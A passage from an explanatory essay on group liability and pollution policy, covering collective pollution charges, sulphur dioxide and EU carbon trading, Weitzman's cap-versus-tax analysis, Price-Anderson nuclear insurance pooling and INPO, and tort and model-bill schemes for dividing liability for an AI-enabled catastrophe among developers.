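each farm's bill = t × (measured pollution − target)

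Here t is the charge per unit of pollution. If pollution falls below the target, the bill is negative, so the farm receives a payment. Segerson's full version allows different charges for different farms and can add a fixed penalty whenever pollution exceeds the target.

Suppose three farms share a lake with a pollution target of 100 kilograms, and each kilogram above the target does $50 of damage. The regulator sets t, the charge per kilogram above the target, at $50 for each farm, so if the lake contains 110 kilograms, each farm pays $500. A farm that cuts one kilogram saves $50, so it will make any cut that costs less than the damage it prevents. If the farms instead split a single $50 charge equally, each would save only about $17 per kilogram and would refuse a cut that cost $30. Miceli and Segerson's landfill rule works the same way, because each firm pays for all the damage its waste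 adds.

If the farms collude, the charge gives them a reason to cut runoff too much. Together they save $150 for each kilogram they cut, so they would be willing to spend $140 to prevent $50 of damage. The charge also makes farms pay for other people's conduct. A farmer who has eliminated all runoff still owes $500 if the neighbours keep polluting as before, and a wet year can raise everyone's bill. With thousands of farms, one farmer's cut might be too small to measure, which would weaken the incentive to make it.

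*Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards* (Spraggon, 2002) tested this kind of combined charge and payment in laboratory experiments. The scheme brought groups close to their target, although individual players often polluted more or less than the theory predicted. Florida has tried something similar near the Everglades, where a 1994 law taxed farmland by the acre and gave farmers credits if the phosphorus leaving the whole farming area fell by more than 25%. Farmers probably accepted this more easily than they would have accepted an unlimited charge, because the most they could lose was the tax.

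### Trading sulphur dioxide

Power stations are much easier to monitor than farms. In 1990 the US Congress set a cap, with tradable allowances, on their emissions of sulphur dioxide, a gas that causes acid rain and damages people's lungs. Trading began in 1995 with 110 mostly coal-fired plants, and in 2000 the programme expanded to nearly all large fossil-fuel power stations. The cap reached its final level of 8.95 million tons a year in 2010, compared with emissions of about 15.7 million tons in 1990.

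Most allowances were free. The basic formula from 2000 combined a benchmark with each plant's past fuel use:

allowances = average yearly fuel use in 1985–87 × 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu ÷ 2,000

A Btu is a unit of heat, and a US ton is 2,000 pounds. A plant that had burned 50 trillion Btu of coal a year therefore received 30,000 allowances, whether its coal was high or low in sulphur. Instruments in the chimneys recorded emissions continuously. For each ton its allowances didn't cover, a plant owed $2,000, adjusted for inflation, and lost one allowance from the following year. For most of the first decade an allowance cost between $100 and $200, so complying was far cheaper.

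Emissions fell below the 2010 cap in 2007 and to about 5 million tons by 2010. Schmalensee and Stavins (2013), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report estimates that trading made the cuts 15% to 90% cheaper than other kinds of regulation would have. But they point out that railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper to transport, so some plants would have switched to it anyway.

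The market collapsed because of later rules. In 2005 EPA issued a stricter rule for eastern states, which would have required plants there to use two or more allowances per ton. The price of an allowance rose above $1,600 by the end of that year. In *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008), a federal appeals court found the rule unlawful. The Clean Air Act requires each state to stop pollution that significantly harms the states downwind, and regional trading could not guarantee that any particular state would do so. EPA's 2011 replacement set separate limits for each state and did not accept the old allowances, which sold for less than a dollar by 2012.

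### Hot spots

An allowance market works well only if a unit from one source does the same damage as a unit from another. Suppose a ton of sulphur dioxide does $1,000 of damage when it comes from a remote western plant and $5,000 from a plant upwind of a large eastern city. If the western plant cuts 1,000 tons and the eastern plant buys and uses the spare allowances, total emissions stay the same but the damage rises by $4 million.

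Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, found this pattern in the US market. They estimated that in 2002 trading saved power companies about $210 million compared with a uniform emissions standard, but that health damage was about $2.4 billion higher than if each plant had emitted only what its own allowances permitted. Allowances had moved from plants west of the Mississippi to plants in the east, where more people breathed the pollution. The programme as a whole still did a lot of good by greatly reducing total emissions.

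Trading can also concentrate pollution in parts of a single city. In the 1990s regulators in Los Angeles let companies avoid some pollution controls by paying to scrap old cars. *Pollution Trading and Environmental Injustice* (Drury et al., 1999) reports that oil companies used these credits instead of capturing the vapours that escaped when they loaded tankers. The vapours collected around a few mostly Latino neighbourhoods near the harbour, whereas the cars had spread their pollution over the whole region. They were also more dangerous than the cars' exhaust because they contained benzene, which causes cancer.

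A regulator can correct for such differences by setting an exchange rate between allowances. In the sulphur example, the eastern plant would have to buy five western allowances for each extra ton. The regulator can also forbid sales into the worst-affected area. Either remedy requires good estimates of the damage from each source, and restrictions on trade reduce the savings that justified the market.

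### The European carbon market

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted, so hot spots are not a problem for the gas itself, though other pollutants from the same chimney can still harm people nearby. The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, covers about 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the European Commission's *On the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025). Each allowance permits its holder to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the amount of another greenhouse gas that causes the same warming.

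National governments at first proposed their own allocations, and the cap was the sum of them, as ICAP's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* explains. Governments gave most allowances away, based on past emissions. Each had reason to be generous to its own industries, since a stricter allocation would disadvantage them against competitors elsewhere in the EU.

The first yearly reports, in April 2006, showed that emissions in several countries were well below expectations. The price of an allowance fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). Companies could not save these allowances for use after 2007, and Ifri, a French research institute, reported that the price eventually dropped below 20 cents.

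Ellerman and Buchner caution that spare allowances do not by themselves prove that governments handed out too many, because a company may have cut its emissions to sell the surplus. That is a good reason not to judge any single company by its surplus. But once the price of allowances had fallen almost to zero, the cap gave companies hardly any reason to cut emissions further.

The next surplus had different causes. The 2008 financial crisis reduced industrial output and therefore emissions, but the number of allowances stayed the same. Companies also used credits for 1,058 million tonnes of emission cuts in other countries to meet their obligations. By 2013 the surplus was about 2.1 billion allowances, roughly equal to one year's cap. The price did not fall to zero because companies could now save unused allowances for later.

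In 2013 the EU replaced national caps with a single EU-wide cap and made auctions the main method of allocation. Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*, puts the auctioned share at about 57% of allowances. Industrial plants receive most of the rest free, in amounts set by benchmarks based on the cleanest 10% of plants making each product. A plant that emits more than its benchmark allows has to buy allowances to cover the difference.

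Since 2019, the EU has used a reserve to adjust the supply of allowances, withholding some from auction when too many are in circulation. It has cancelled 3.2 billion allowances since 2023. The price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80, and averaged about €73 at auction in 2025. The surplus for that year was still 1.02 billion allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*.

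Enforcement has been more reliable than allocation. Most installations calculate their emissions, for example from the fuel they burn, and independent verifiers check the figures. Only 3.2% measure their emissions continuously. A company pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne it emits without an allowance, and still has to hand over the missing allowance. In 2024, companies responsible for more than 99% of emissions from power, industry and aviation complied on time.

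Emissions under the system fell by 1.3% in 2025 and are now about half their 2005 level, according to official figures reported in Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026). The cap does not account for the whole decline, because governments also subsidised renewable power and the allowance price was low for many years.

The 2026 cap for power, industry and shipping is 1,185 million tonnes, compared with an initial cap of 2,096 million in 2005, when the system covered a different set of countries and industries. The cap is due to fall by 4.3% a year until 2027 and by 4.4% a year after that. These percentages are of a fixed baseline, not the previous year's cap, so the cap falls by about 90 million tonnes a year and would reach zero around 2040.

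In July 2026 the European Commission proposed slowing the yearly reduction to 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, according to its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). Some industries would keep receiving free allowances until 2038, four years longer than planned. The Commission argues that the current path goes further than the EU's climate law requires. By a rough calculation, the new path would allow about 1.3 billion more tonnes of emissions by 2040. Dwyer quotes figures of 1.4 billion from a Green member of the European Parliament and 2 billion from the environmental group WWF.

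The think tank Sandbag expects the slower path to bring back a surplus. Its *EU ETS review impact on the market balance* (2026) tested the proposed cap against a scenario in which the system's emissions fall by 89% from 2005 to 2040, and found that the cap turned a shortage of 363 million allowances into a surplus of 736 million. The Commission also wants to stop cancelling allowances in the reserve and keep them as a buffer, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market*. The proposals are still under negotiation. In November a leaked compromise offered industry further protection from rising carbon costs, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

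### A cap or a tax?

A cap fixes the amount of pollution and lets the price vary, which is how the European price could collapse. A tax fixes the price and lets the amount of pollution vary. The economist Martin Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which is better when the regulator is unsure how much it will cost firms to cut pollution:

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

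Here b is how quickly the damage from each extra tonne rises as pollution increases, c is how quickly the cost of each further cut rises, and σ² measures the uncertainty about costs. If b is larger than c, the result is negative and a cap is better.

Suppose a regulator expects the ideal cut to be 50 million tonnes, where cutting the last tonne costs $50 and prevents $50 of damage. Each further million tonnes of cuts raises the cost of cutting one more tonne by $1. But the true cost is equally likely to be $20 a tonne higher or lower than expected. A cap makes firms cut 50 million tonnes either way. Under a $50 tax, they cut 30 million tonnes if costs are high and 70 million if costs are low.

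The table shows how much society loses on average under each policy, compared with a regulator who knew the costs in advance:

| Rise in damage per tonne for each extra million tonnes of pollution | Loss under the cap | Loss under the tax |
|---|---|---|
| $4 (steep) | $40 million | $640 million |
| $0.25 (gentle) | $160 million | $10 million |

If damage rises steeply with emissions, cutting 20 million tonnes too little is dangerous, so the certainty of a cap is worth more than the money a tax might save. Missing the target matters less than forcing firms to make very expensive cuts when damage rises gently. Many economists favour a carbon tax because one year's emissions add only a little to what is already in the atmosphere, so the damage from each extra tonne that year stays about the same.

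Weitzman's formula assumes that costs and damages follow straight lines and that errors about one are unrelated to errors about the other. Under those assumptions, uncertainty about damage doesn't affect the choice, because it costs the same under a tax as under a cap. A threshold in the damage doesn't fit a straight line, but it strengthens the case for a cap. If a lake's fish all die once a pollutant passes a certain level, a tax set slightly too low could kill them, while a cap below that level would protect them. The regulator still has to know roughly where the threshold is, because a cap above it would not save the fish.

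## Who pays when the loss is larger than any contributor can bear?

A cap may prevent a disaster, but if one happens anyway, the victims need someone who can pay. A big enough loss would bankrupt whoever caused it, so some industries require their other members to pay part of it.

### Why firms ignore losses they can't pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how much care a firm takes when it could cause more damage than it can pay for. Under strict liability, a firm that cares only about its average costs chooses the precautions that minimise:

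firm's expected cost = cost of precautions + chance of an accident × (the loss or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller)

Society's expected cost always includes the whole loss. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion risks a $1 trillion loss, which it treats as a loss of $10 billion. It has three options each year:

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of an accident | Firm's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
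|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Basic | $40 million | 0.5% | $90 million | $5.04 billion |
| Full | $1.04 billion | 0.1% | $1.05 billion | $2.04 billion |

The firm takes only the basic precautions, although the full ones would leave society $3 billion better off. It may also be in a business it ought to leave, because a project that brings in $500 million a year looks very profitable to the firm even if it costs society about $5 billion on average.

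A negligence rule works somewhat better than strict liability, because a firm that takes full precautions owes nothing. In this example, a firm would take them if it had more than $200 billion, compared with $250 billion under the other rule. A firm with $10 billion would be careless under both.

The firm has no reason to buy insurance voluntarily. With only basic precautions, full cover would cost at least $5 billion a year, and 99% of that would pay for losses the firm could otherwise leave to its victims. The law could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can see what precautions the firm takes, the firm will pay for full precautions because they cut its premium from $5 billion to $1 billion. If the insurer can't see them, the firm no longer has anything of its own at stake, so it drops even the basic precautions it would take uninsured. Shavell's example is a utility that skimps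 on training its nuclear operators because its insurer can't judge the training.

There is some evidence that the problem is real. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of it, and a study by Boomhower of oil and gas drilling that found compulsory insurance can help. But no insurer could pay out $1 trillion, and in the 1950s none would fully cover even a serious nuclear accident.

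### Every reactor owner pays

American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has extended through 2065.

The Act makes a reactor's owner assume all liability to the public for nuclear damage, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. If a faulty pump causes a meltdown, the victims don't have to work out whether to blame the owner, the designer or the pump's manufacturer. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences.

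The money comes in layers. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors in the country share the excess equally, reactor by reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because nobody owes them until after an accident. The Code of Federal Regulations limits them to $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, and the owners may also owe a 5% surcharge. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme, which gives a ceiling of:

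$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion

If an accident did $5 billion of damage, insurance would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners would pay the remaining $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. A company with 20 undamaged reactors would pay about $950 million, while a company whose only reactor melted down would pay about $47 million.

Victims might have to wait for some of the money, because no owner has to pay more than $24.714 million per reactor in a year. The second layer can therefore bring in only about $2.3 billion a year, and collecting a full premium would take until the seventh year.

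The owners might also be unable to pay. In *Senate Hearing 107-666*, a U.S. senator asked how the government could be sure of collecting premiums that make up most of the cover but fall due only after a disaster. The regulations require owners to prove every year that they could pay, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or enough cash flow. If an owner defaults, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can pay the premium itself, suspend the owner's licence and claim the owner's property as security. The other owners don't have to cover the missing share, whereas they would if a court reallocated it.

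The second layer has never paid anything. The worst US accident was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million that private insurance then provided.

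If the damage from an accident exceeded the ceiling, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more money, and the Act doesn't specify where it would come from. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the US scheme would provide up to $47.8 billion for a similar accident, because three reactors were involved and the second layer would pay once for each. More than $42 billion would remain unpaid.

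Charging per reactor has some odd effects. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as a single reactor and owes at most $165.9 million. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors owes nothing to the second layer, because the scheme leaves out any reactor under 100 megawatts.

### Other countries' reactors, oil spills and failed insurers

Two families of treaties, which began with the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, set similar rules in many other countries. They make the operator strictly liable and, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains, direct all claims to it. The largest difference from the American system is who pays once the operator's cover runs out. Under the Brussels convention that supplements the Paris one, taxpayers pay instead of other reactor owners. The operator covers at least €700 million, the country with the reactor brings the total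 to €1.2 billion, and all the member governments together add the last €300 million.

Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, did not have enough money to pay what it owed. The government advanced the money through a new public body and required the other nuclear operators to contribute.

The United States belongs to a newer treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which would add about $57 million in compensation after a nuclear accident in the US. The treaty also requires the US to contribute after an accident in another member country. Congress decided in 2007 that companies supplying nuclear equipment and services should pay the American contribution. In February 2025 the Department of Energy was still working on a formula to divide the contribution among them.

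For oil spills from tankers, the shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. An international fund pays for damage above that limit, or if the owner can't pay. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member country:

company's levy = amount the fund needs × tonnes the company received ÷ tonnes all contributors received

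If the fund needs $100 million, a refinery that received 1% of the oil owes $1 million. It owes the same whether it hired modern or rusty tankers, so the levy does little to encourage safer shipping. The fund's payouts are also capped. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, about €172 million was available for much larger losses, and the fund at first paid only 15% of each claim. Member countries have since created an optional additional fund that raises the total to about $1 billion.

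Every US state has at least one guaranty association, which pays the customers of insurers that fail, usually up to a fixed amount per claim. The association then collects the money from the surviving insurers in proportion to the premiums they charge in that state.

| Pool | Who pays | What sets each share |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson, second layer | Owners of large US reactors | Number of reactors |
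| Brussels convention, top layer | Member governments | National income and reactor capacity |
| International oil fund | Companies receiving oil by sea | Tonnes received |
| Guaranty association | Surviving insurers | Premiums |

None of these shares depends on how careful the contributor is. That makes them easy to calculate, but a careful contributor pays as much as a careless one of the same size.

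### Do members watch each other?

People who have to pay for each other's accidents have a reason to prevent them, but that reason is weak for any one member of a large pool. Suppose a $10 million programme of inspections would reduce the expected claims on the 95 reactors by $50 million. The owner of one reactor would save only about $530,000, so it wouldn't pay for the programme alone. If all the owners split the cost, each would pay about $105,000 per reactor to save that $530,000. The pool therefore gives its members a reason to set up a joint inspector, provided they can agree to pay for one.

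The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) describes how it works. INPO teams evaluate each plant's staff, equipment, procedures and management, and by 2010 they had carried out more than 1,200 reviews. INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, but their writers softened their criticism because utility bosses were nervous about publicity. It now sends each report only to the plant's owner. Once a year, though, the chief executives meet and see how every company's plants rank, a practice one of them called "management by embarrassment".

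INPO can't close a plant, but it can put a lot of pressure on the owner. At Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, it found managers unwilling to enforce standards, and serious problems again a year later. INPO's president wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, without much effect. An industry panel then criticised the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement, and the plant improved. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also put pressure on the company by ordering the plant to shut down in 1987, after finding that operators were sleeping on duty.

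Plants across the country also improved. American reactors produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. Taylor and Wolak cite a study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island, especially at plants where it had been highest. Both trends are signs of good management, but they measure the risk of a meltdown only indirectly.

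INPO also shares the credit with other changes. The government tightened its own supervision after 1979. The number of companies operating nuclear plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012, and experienced operators took over plants from less experienced ones. Some states began to reward owners for running their reactors more of the time, and other owners started selling electricity at market prices, so every outage cost them money.

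*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested part of this explanation. About half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies. Hausman found that safety at these reactors improved after the sales, relative to the rest. INPO inspected both groups, so its inspections alone can't easily explain the difference. But the comparison can't measure any improvement that INPO brought to all reactors equally.

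The shared bill probably wasn't what led owners to create INPO, either. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made owners realise that they insured each other under Price-Anderson. But they had been liable for retrospective premiums since 1975 without setting up an inspector, and in 1979 the most they could owe was $5 million per reactor. They had much more to lose if the public turned against nuclear power and the government closed their plants. The head of Detroit Edison told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak point out that other sources of electricity could replace nuclear power, whereas banks could expect the government to keep the financial system going after a crisis.

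A separate mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves, links insurance to inspection more clearly. Its members must join INPO, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024). Trout attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, a shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of government action. The other pools lack most of these conditions. For instance, an insurer has no right to inspect a competitor's accounts, even though it may have to pay that competitor's customers.

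### Is the ceiling a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson say its ceiling on liability lets nuclear companies avoid part of the cost of their risks. Heyes (2002) argues in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* that investors generally choose worthwhile projects if they face the full consequences of their decisions.

The size of the subsidy depends mostly on the probability of the worst accident, which nobody knows well. Suppose that accident would do $200 billion of damage, of which the scheme would pay $16.3 billion. If each reactor has a one in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the missing cover is worth about $1.8 million per reactor annually, rising to $18 million if the chance is one in 10,000. For comparison, the average site pays about $1.5 million a year for its private insurance.

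Supporters answer that victims get a reliable source of money, and Trout adds that bankruptcy limits every firm's liability anyway. A ceiling well above what the firm could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, therefore improves on unlimited liability. This is a good answer for the victims. If a company worth $10 billion caused $100 billion of damage, they could collect at most $10 billion under unlimited liability, but $16.3 billion under Price-Anderson. The ceiling has risen a long way since 1987, when *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell) put the required cover at about $660 million.

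Price-Anderson is much weaker at giving the company an incentive to prevent accidents. Unlimited liability would have cost the company everything it owned, while Price-Anderson charges it at most $165.9 million per reactor. The rest of the money comes from its insurers and competitors. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also notes that limiting a company's liability doesn't limit the danger.

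Reactor owners still have strong reasons to be careful, because a meltdown destroys an expensive plant and ends the income from it. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, many times what the insurers paid the public. Companies would lack this incentive in an industry where they could cause a disaster and keep their most valuable assets.

### Do premiums reflect the risk?

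Retrospective premiums don't depend on how safe a reactor is, since every large reactor owes the same amount. In the first layer, American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that provides the private insurance, sends engineers to inspect each site and charges more where they find problems. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, reports that these surcharges correlate with the government's safety reports and with INPO's confidential ratings.

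Trout also argues that the insurers judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But their figure looks too high for today's plants. With 95 reactors, it would mean a serious accident roughly every four years, and the United States has had none since 1979.

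Even a perfectly accurate premium would have a limited effect, because private insurance covers only the first $500 million. After inflation, that is not much more than the insurers offered in 1957. A safety system that prevented a $100 billion accident but had no effect on small ones would save the insurers at most $500 million, so they could offer the owner only a small discount for installing it.

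## Could liability rules divide an AI catastrophe among developers?

Price-Anderson makes a whole industry pay for one member's accident, but AI has no such scheme. For now, the victims of an AI catastrophe would rely mainly on tort law, and whom they could sue would depend on how it happened.

Suppose attackers use AI to shut down power grids and hospitals, causing $500 billion in damage. Four companies, A, B, C and D, make models that might have helped the attackers.

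### One company's model is the known cause

If investigators find that the attackers used A's model, the victims can hold A liable by proving that it was negligent, that the attack would not have happened without that negligence, and that A could have foreseen this kind of misuse. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect courts in different states to disagree about foreseeability, as they have about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. B, C and D owe nothing, even if their models were just as dangerous.

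But other companies may have worked on A's model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the host describes a model that one company trains, a second fine-tunes for a particular task and a third sells. Weil answers that the victims could potentially sue all three. Where joint and several liability applies, they could collect the full damages from whichever company can pay.

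Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, notes that Google remained a defendant in a suit over a teenager's suicide even though it had not released the chatbot involved. The suit alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. Hilbert would divide liability according to how much each company's decisions shaped the harmful output, but concedes that these proportions are hard to prove. One suggestion is to follow the Superfund law on hazardous waste and make each contributor prove that it owes less than the full amount.

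### Nobody can identify the model

Now suppose the attackers wiped their computers. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out that courts sometimes relax the rules of proof when a whole class of victims would otherwise lose. In the US case *Zuchowicz*, the judge held that if a negligent act made a kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. That inference would help to show that a careless release made the attack possible, but not whether the release was A's or B's.

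A court could instead treat the developers like the two hunters in *Summers* and make each prove that its model was not involved. But if C had been careful, or if the attackers might have used a fifth model from a company the victims can't sue, the victims could not show that one of the careless defendants caused the harm.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability suits such cases because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some of the harm may appear only years later, as it did with DES. But courts have been reluctant to apply the rule to products that aren't interchangeable, and AI models differ greatly in how readily they would help an attacker.

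In the table below, D's model has only 5% of all use but is twenty times as likely as the others to help with an attack:

| Developer | Share of use | Owes by market share | Share of the risk | Owes by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $250 billion | 26% | $128 billion |
| B | 30% | $150 billion | 15% | $77 billion |
| C | 15% | $75 billion | 8% | $38 billion |
| D | 5% | $25 billion | 51% | $256 billion |

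Dividing liability by market share would make A pay ten times as much as D, although D's model is twice as likely to be the one the attackers used. How to measure market share is also unclear, since D's share of sales is zero if it gives its model away. Wisconsin's risk-contribution rule would let a jury correct for these differences, and researchers could at least test all four models on the same dangerous requests.

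AI models often leave records too, whereas nobody could trace a DES pill after decades. When customers use a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can log their requests. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run a copy privately. Ramakrishnan argues that the need to prove causation therefore gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier kind of release. Negligence can partly offset this incentive because a jury can count the choice to publish against the developer, but strict liability has no similar offset.

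Some versions of market-share liability might reduce this problem. Lior expects it to encourage companies to track their products. Under Washington's rule for DES, companies that can't clear themselves start with equal shares. If A and B have complete logs showing that no attacker used their models, they owe nothing, and C and D start at $250 billion each. But the logs could also prove that the attacker used A's model, so the incentive to keep them is mixed.

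Copies of one open-weight model are more like DES pills. Suppose twenty hosting companies run identical copies with the same safeguards, and an attacker used one of them, but no one knows which. A host with 30% of the traffic then has about a 30% chance of having served the attacker. But the victims already know who made the model, so they would need market-share liability only if the developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. If the attacker ran a private copy, the victims would have no host to sue, and users can alter their copies so that some become more dangerous than others.

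### Several companies' models combine

The attackers might use A's model to find flaws in the software that runs the power grid and B's model to write code that exploits them. If the attack needed both models, each is a but-for cause of an indivisible harm, like the two factories that killed the fish. Where joint and several liability survives, the victims can collect the full $500 billion from either developer if both were negligent. Elsewhere they would have to collect from both developers to recover the full amount.

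Causation is harder to prove if A's model could have written the code just as well. B can then argue that its own model made no difference. Under the NESS test, B's model would still be a cause because the attackers actually used it, but many American courts would start with the but-for test.

### A rival only added pressure

In the last case, D's model had nothing to do with the attack, but A cut its own safety tests short because D was about to launch a competing product.

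In a pending suit, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, makes a similar allegation against OpenAI. The family, which is not suing Google, claims that OpenAI moved up the release of its GPT-4o model to beat Google's Gemini by a day and squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly.

Even if A would have tested for longer without D, D breached no duty to the victims, because launching a product is lawful. *Bierczynski*, the case of the two racing drivers, covers people who join an unlawful race, and the judges in *Sindell* refused to treat companies as partners just because they had copied each other. A third lab would therefore probably owe nothing in tort for making the labs go faster, even though this alone adds a lot of danger in Gan's model.

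### The ARCH Act

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (the ARCH Act) is a model bill for state legislatures, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so there would be no need to prove negligence. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

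Only frontier developers in the harmful model's "chain of development" are jointly and severally liable. The chain includes whoever built the base model, substantially improved it or released its parameters. A developer that pays can claim contribution from the others based on how much each developer's work caused the harm, how much it shaped the way people were using the model, and how close the developer's actions were to the harm.

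The chain leaves out a rival that only added competitive pressure. It could include some unwilling contributors, though, because it covers models made by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If developer B distilled developer A's model without permission, the victims of B's model might try to sue A as well. A could argue that its contribution was too remote.

A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though each state could change that figure. A small firm that strips the safeguards from A's model would therefore owe nothing under the Act, but the victims could still sue it under other laws. The Act also exempts ordinary deployers, cloud providers and users. The developer of an open-weight model is liable for foreseeable catastrophes within five years of the release, including those involving altered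 copies. The victims would still have to show whose model it was.

The death threshold applies to a single event or to one developer's models over twelve months. If ten developers' models each caused 99 deaths in separate incidents in one year, 990 people would die without any developer reaching the threshold. The mercury rule has the same gap, where each factory stays within its own limit. The victims' families could still sue under ordinary tort law, but without the benefit of strict liability.

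The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion bill, has no such threshold. It would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model if their own conduct was a proximate cause. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could infer that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer. These rules would help victims identify the model, at least when it ran on the developer's own servers.

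Ramakrishnan objects that, as in Shavell's model, strict liability gives a company less reason than negligence does to limit disasters it couldn't pay for. Under strict liability, a developer with less than $1 trillion would lose everything whether it did $1 trillion or $5 trillion of damage, so it would choose the more profitable release even if that release was more destructive.

### Making rivals pay the rest

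Ben Gil Friedman, a law student, would charge all the other frontier developers when one of them can't pay. Under the scheme that Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, which copies the guaranty associations that pay the customers of failed insurers, rivals would cover the excess in proportion to their riskiness:

rival's payment = unpaid damages × its risk score ÷ all rivals' risk scores

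A company's risk score might depend on its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose A owes $500 billion but has only $100 billion. If B, C and D have risk scores of 50, 30 and 20, they pay $200 billion, $120 billion and $80 billion of the remaining $400 billion.

Friedman wants the formula to reward safer companies, but these inputs mostly measure size. A large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one, and the easiest way for a developer to reduce its bill would be to shrink. To reward care, the formula would also need to include measures of safety, such as independent test results.

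The usual worry about such schemes is moral hazard, the temptation to take more risks when others will pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to charge rivals only after the company responsible has run out of money. That company would still lose everything it has, so it would have as much reason to be careful as it does now. But bankruptcy might be undesirable if the company was close to an important safety discovery or if a more reckless competitor would buy its assets. Rivals could therefore start paying earlier, for example once damages exceed a fixed sum or a set percentage of what the company can pay. In that case, Friedman suggests treating the payments as loans and restricting the company's access to government grants.

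Friedman also argues that moral hazard exists already, because companies can leave their victims with the losses they can't pay. If rivals bore those losses instead, they would have a reason to watch each other, and a stronger one than reactor owners have. The owner of a single reactor pays only about 1% of the second layer under Price-Anderson, whereas B would pay half of what A couldn't pay.

The scheme could also bankrupt the rivals. If D has only $60 billion, it can't pay its $80 billion share, and if it expects to lose everything in A's disaster, it has less to protect by being careful itself. Kornhauser and Revesz found the same domino effect in their landfill example. A liability cap like Price-Anderson's would limit this danger but leave more victims unpaid.

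The scheme starts with a liable company, so it does nothing when nobody can identify the model.

| Cause of the catastrophe | Who pays under negligence law | Who pays under the ARCH Act | Who pays under Friedman's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known model | Negligent companies behind it | Frontier developers in its chain | Liable companies, then other frontier developers |
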